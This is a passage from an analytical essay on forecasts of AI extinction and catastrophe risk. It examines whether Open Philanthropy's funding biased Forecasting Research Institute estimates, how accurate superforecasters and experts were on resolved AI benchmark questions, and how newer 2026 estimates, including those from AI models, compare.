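They can answer, with good reason, that a low estimate from a study that leans towards alarm should be more convincing than one from a neutral study. People likewise give extra weight to an admission that hurts the person making it, because few people would invent one. Bayes' rule supports this, as the following example with invented numbers shows. A reader begins by thinking the true risk is equally likely to be low or high.

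| | Neutral study | Study that leans towards alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a low estimate if the risk is low | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of a low estimate if the risk is high | 20% | 5% |
| Reader's confidence that the risk is low, after a low estimate | 80% | 91% |
| Reader's confidence that the risk is high, after a high estimate | 80% | 66% |

If a funder is worried about AI extinction, a skeptic can believe the low estimates it funds and discount the high ones without cherry-picking, as long as the skeptic decided which way the funder leans before seeing the result.

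However, the low estimate is also evidence about the funder. Suppose a reader thinks the study is equally likely to be neutral or biased towards alarm. A low estimate should then make them 84% confident that the risk is low, and reduce their belief in the bias from 50% to about 35%. That confidence is only four percentage points higher than if they had known the study was neutral, so the finding gains little extra weight from going against the funder's interest. A skeptic who gives it that extra weight also has to become less suspicious of the funder. It would be inconsistent to keep quoting 0.38% as the other side's admission while still saying that the other side's funding always produces alarming results.

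The bonus also depends on whether the funder could have influenced the answer. The superforecasters qualified through their accuracy, nobody paid them for their own estimates of extinction, and Open Philanthropy covered none of the tournament's costs. The neutral column therefore fits their median better, and the 0.38% deserves about as much trust as any group of good forecasters would get on a question this distant. The experts' 3% is more open to influence, because people worried about AI had more influence over who took part and what they had read.

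It is also debatable how far the result went against anyone's interest. Schukraft saw it as a challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI, but Matthews found the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction from all causes frightening. AI safety advocates included the low estimates on a page meant to explain why people should worry.

A skeptic looking for a finding against Open Philanthropy's interest would find better evidence in work that Open Philanthropy paid for. One example is the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report. Another may be the expert estimates that the Forecasting Research Institute quoted in 2026, which probably came from the panel of AI experts that Open Philanthropy funded in October 2024. Those experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, compared with 5% from the tournament's AI experts in 2022. The later group gave the lower estimate despite four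 years of rapid progress in AI, and its panel was probably paid for by a funder worried about AI. But the two groups had different members and may have answered differently worded questions, so the lower estimate doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

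## What later accuracy checks showed

A funder that expects readers to stop believing a low estimate loses little by letting it appear. The value of the 0.38% estimate as evidence about funder bias therefore depends partly on how well superforecasters predict AI, and on how well Open Philanthropy's staff thought they did in 2023.

There was some reason to doubt superforecasters' predictions about AI. In August 2023, a month after the tournament's results came out, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that AI progress had surprised superforecasters and most researchers. Jacob Steinhardt had run a contest in 2021 in which superforecasters predicted the best AI scores of June 2022. They expected about 13% on MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions, but the best model got 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects,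 and the best model got 68%.

Those results were known about a year before FRI released the 0.38% estimate. A well-informed grantmaker could have guessed that the group behind it would underestimate AI progress, which makes its publication somewhat weaker evidence of tolerance. The Planned Obsolescence post also reported that, on the tournament's questions about MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt thought AI researchers had done reasonably well, while superforecasters had again expected too little progress. But those were only two of the tournament's questions, and FRI did not publish a wider check until 2025.

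### The first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared the superforecasters' accuracy with that of experts answering questions in their own fields. It also compared both groups with educated members of the public and with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

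Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The public was far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants did not beat either simple rule, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a reason to prefer a median such as 0.38% to any one person's forecast.

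Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
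| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying each column would give the probability of all four, about 0.003% for the superforecasters and 0.2% for the experts. The results would then favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But they aren't independent, since the same general progress in language models probably led to all of them. Treating them as a single typical question gives a ratio of just under 3 to 1. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be much weaker evidence, favoring one group over the other by only 1.03 to 1.

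The superforecasters made up for their less accurate AI forecasts on other questions, including those about climate technology. Both groups overestimated progress there, but the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Expecting less change than the experts did seems to have made superforecasters more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI. It isn't obvious whether human extinction from AI is more like the hydrogen question or the AI questions, because it would require both a very capable technology and an enormous effect on the physical world.

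### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

FRI also tested whether participants who did well on the short-run questions gave different estimates of risk by 2100. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The test could easily have missed a modest relationship. It used 38 questions and at most 169 people, and FRI's summary gives no separate sample size for it. With 169 people, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Scores based on 38 questions also contain a lot of luck. If only a quarter of the variation in those scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.15. The scores also combined AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices, and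 accuracy on those subjects may be only weakly related to a person's judgment of AI.

Still, the tournament's most accurate forecasters showed no tendency to be more or less worried than the others, so neither skeptics nor worried people can cite their accuracy as support. FRI's earlier finding that people who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates also looks less important, because predicting what other people think is a different skill from predicting what will happen.

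### Forecasts since the tournament

Superforecasters kept underestimating AI progress after 2022. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and mostly only the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

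Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Specialists also made some very large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians had not yet formally validated the result.

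Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to compare. But he also counted his own mistakes, including his forecast of a 7% chance of such a mathematical result by the end of 2027, and other evidence supports him. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asked in November and December 2025, expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. Todd, who is on the panel, puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025.

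Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that some forecasters expected scores of around 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, but models scored only about 80%.

Superforecasters have also revised their views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. On this question at least, superforecasters had gone from expecting slower progress than the experts did to expecting faster progress.

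### From capability to danger

An estimate of extinction combines a judgment about how capable AI will become with a judgment about what it would then do. Roughly,

chance of extinction from AI = chance of very capable AI × chance that such AI causes extinction

The resolved AI questions test only the first factor. A forecaster could be badly wrong about how AI would do in a mathematics competition and still be right that killing every human is extremely difficult.

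The tournament's own data suggest how much the first factor matters. When the organisers told superforecasters to assume artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose by a factor of about 4.4. Applying the same increase to the tournament's 0.38% gives about 1.7%, still below the AI experts' 3%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report also gave a low overall estimate, even though they were more pessimistic than he was about whether people would build dangerous systems.

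*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a similar ratio for a different outcome. Its panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2% if AI progressed slowly to 2030, remaining a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly, matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt.

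Someone who wrongly expected slow progress might therefore understate the danger by a factor of about five. Both comparisons suggest that correcting the error about capability would raise the low estimate several times over without making it high. Multiplying the 0.38% by five would not give a corrected forecast, because the superforecasters had already given some weight to rapid progress and were forecasting extinction rather than catastrophe.

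It remains unclear how likely the rapid scenario is. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, one reader pointed out that respondents had predicted what share of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030, not how likely each scenario was. FRI agreed to correct a related error in its description of the answers.

In forecasts about biological weapons, an error about AI capability fed directly into an estimate of harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the effect of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Participants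 did not expect these abilities before 2030, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that models already had some of them.

The experts' own reasoning implies that their 0.3% estimate was probably too low when they gave it. But they also thought that screening synthetic DNA orders and adding safeguards to the models would bring the risk back close to 0.3%. The danger depends on how people respond as well as on what AI can do, and superforecasters have tended to expect people to respond well. The benchmark results don't test that expectation.

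There is some evidence that AI's effects lag behind its test scores. In June 2023 Open Philanthropy published a staff member's analysis of 69 resolved forecasts about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and research papers, but they showed no overall bias. The staff member warned that some of these measures had little to do with AI's importance. Revenue also later beat expectations, which weakens the idea that only test scores have done so. But Todd notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now.

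### Estimates of catastrophe in 2026

The most recent estimates concern catastrophe, so the right comparison in the tournament is the superforecasters' 2.13%, not their 0.38%.

| Who gave the median estimate | Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% of people die within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Same | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
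| Panel experts, May–June 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | An event kills at least 10% of people | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The panel's experts fall between the tournament's two groups for 2050 and 2100.

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits a probability with a short justification. The institute then takes the median of these forecasts. The weekly updates may be why Harford reported less than 5% for 2050 when the figure at launch was 6%.

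The models' estimates are very close to those of the tournament's AI experts, but they are not independent confirmation, because models that search the web can find earlier forecasts and the arguments about them, including those from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The models also disagreed with one another, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% in FRI's launch figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) justifies using the models by their record on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the models' record has the same weakness as the superforecasters' record, because both are built on questions that resolve soon enough to score.

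AI forecasters may also share the human tendency to underestimate AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both done so every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some experts deny that forecasters have this problem, and a single 5% event proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck. Alexander also reports that when FRI tested AI models about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions. This is a reason for caution about the dashboard's conditional estimate that risk by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high if AI progressed faster than the models expected.

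The dashboard includes smaller disasters, which offer a better chance to check forecasts of danger. Harford counts this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and perhaps learn something about larger ones. The panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%, so superforecasters were slightly more worried about harm on this scale. Both groups thought that if such an event occurred, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. That implies a probability of roughly 16% to 18% by then, high enough for the outcome to be informative within a few years.

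### Whether the accuracy findings suited the funder

FRI published both the low estimates and the best evidence against the superforecasters' judgment about AI. That evidence was more convenient for Open Philanthropy than the estimates were, because it made the number that skeptics liked to quote less credible and supported an argument that Cotra had made two years earlier. FRI published it seven months after Open Philanthropy made its largest grants to FRI.

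FRI had little opportunity to rig the accuracy results. The organisers wrote the questions in 2022, when they could not have known that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad three years later. The outcomes are public, and the organisers had promised participants bonuses for accuracy from the start, so someone would have to score the forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did not emphasize the same results in its two announcements. In its blog post, it put the AI results first and wrote that respondents had underestimated progress, "especially superforecasters". In its Effective Altruism Forum post, it led with the overall parity between the groups and mentioned that both had underestimated AI progress, but left out that superforecasters had done worse. Many of the people most worried about AI read that forum, so it would have been the natural place to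 publicize the superforecasters' worse performance.

FRI reported no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views on risk, which is even less convenient for a funder worried about AI. Only a finding that more accurate forecasters were more afraid of AI would have restored credibility to the high estimates. FRI then published the panel's estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100, less than half the figure from the tournament's AI experts, although Open Philanthropy had paid for the panel.

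The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One of them asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If the superforecasters do better this time, how FRI reports it will be better evidence about funder bias than its 2025 report was, because a funder worried about AI might prefer not to hear that result.
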